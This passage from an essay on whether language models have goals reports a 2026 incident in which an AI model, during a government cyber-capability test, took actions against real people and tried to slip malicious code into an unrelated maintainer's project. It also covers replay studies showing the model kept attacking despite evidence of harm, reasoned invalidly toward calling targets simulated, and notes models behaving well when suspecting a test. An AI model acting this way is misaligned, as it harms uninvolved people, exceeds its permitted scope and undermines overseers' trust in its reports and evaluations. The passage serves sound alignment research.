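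We also can't use the theorem to learn what an agent wants. The agent in the example is good at achieving whatever goals we give it, and we can recover the same probabilities whether or not it would pursue any goal on its own.

### Is predicting tokens the model's own goal?

A system rewarded in training for one thing may learn to pursue another, or may learn something that isn't a goal at all. So the fact that training rewarded accurate predictions doesn't show that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token, though people who say it has that goal usually give this as their reason.

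In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and went to the far right anyway. Before they moved the coin, nobody could have told from the agent's success whether it was pursuing the coin or the far right of the level. Even afterwards, it was unclear whether the agent had the goal of reaching the end of the level or just a habit of running right.

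A base model passes an undemanding version of Dennett's test. If we assume it wants to predict text accurately, we can predict that it will give a high probability to whichever word usually comes next. But we can also predict a thermometer's reading by assuming it wants to report the temperature. Someone who says that prediction is the model's goal is presumably making the stronger claim that the model does things *because* they make its predictions more accurate.

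This stronger claim has testable consequences. If a model had the goal of predicting its own future text, it could write the same word over and over, making the rest very easy to predict. Everitt and colleagues mention that models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Such repetition would be better evidence of a goal if the model took steps to bring it about, or found a new way back to it after someone interrupted. A chatbot with the goal of predicting what its users would say next might ask them questions with only one likely answer, even when this made it less helpful. If it could search the web, it might look up the text it was about to predict.

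A defender could reply that the model's goal is only to predict the next token, not to make later tokens easier to predict. That goal would be compatible with ordinary helpful answers, but it would be hard to distinguish from having no goal and just producing probabilities. To support the claim, researchers could look inside the network for an estimate of how accurate its prediction will be. If changing this estimate made the network choose a different output or do more computation, the claim would start to explain the network's behavior.

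The same problem arises after post-training, which gives a chatbot a new function. A chatbot rewarded in training for good ratings might pursue ratings, pursue what its users need, or have learned many separate habits that tend to earn good ratings. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave open whether chatbots have desires.

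### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

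During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked only because it thought they were part of the simulation. If so, the incident is evidence of a mistaken belief, not of what the model is willing to do. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the same attack could come from bad priorities or from a mistake.

To find out which it was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that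 the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times with each number of additions, and separately asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But its attack rate didn't change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Different hypotheses about the model's aims predict different results:

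| Hypothesis | Effect of evidence that the maintainer is real | Effect of telling it not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks only because it thinks the maintainer is simulated | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks |
| It wants to finish the task whatever anyone says | No change | No change |
| It wants to finish the task and usually obeys explicit limits, but gives little weight to harm | No change | Fewer attacks |
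| It wants to harm people | No fewer attacks | Little or no change |
| What happened | No change | Down to 3 of 25 |

The results fit the third hypothesis best. "It predicts tokens" would have fitted any of them.

The hypothesis about a mistaken belief could still be right in a different form, because the model's answers to separate questions may not reflect what it believes while it is working. When the researchers questioned it after each step of the replays with 16 additions, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its reasons were often bad. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the test because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers have such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all in favor of the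 conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

If careless reasoning had caused these mistakes, we would expect some of them to favour the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was trying to complete its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. They suspect that training favoured models that reasoned their way to conclusions that let them finish, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

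They also tested eight models, including Mythos 5, on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on someone outside the test in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for Claude Opus 5. All of these models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the differences. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these reasons are accurate, we should expect Mythos 5 to attack more often when attacking is easier.

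We should be more cautious about saying that the newer models have better aims. Several of Anthropic's later models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra instead stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was correct, since every scenario was a simulation. Mythos 5 described the services it was using as real more often than as simulated.

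Mythos 5 may also have continued the attack in the replays because its summary described an attack already in progress, rather than because its goal was to get the flag. The 100 scenarios suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since the model still often attacked when its summary described failed attempts at the task. But it could help explain why 16 additions made so little difference. Researchers could test this by adding an easier, permitted way to get the flag just before the attack. If the model's goal is to get the flag, it should switch to the permitted way, but if it is only following the plan in its summary, it should continue the attack.
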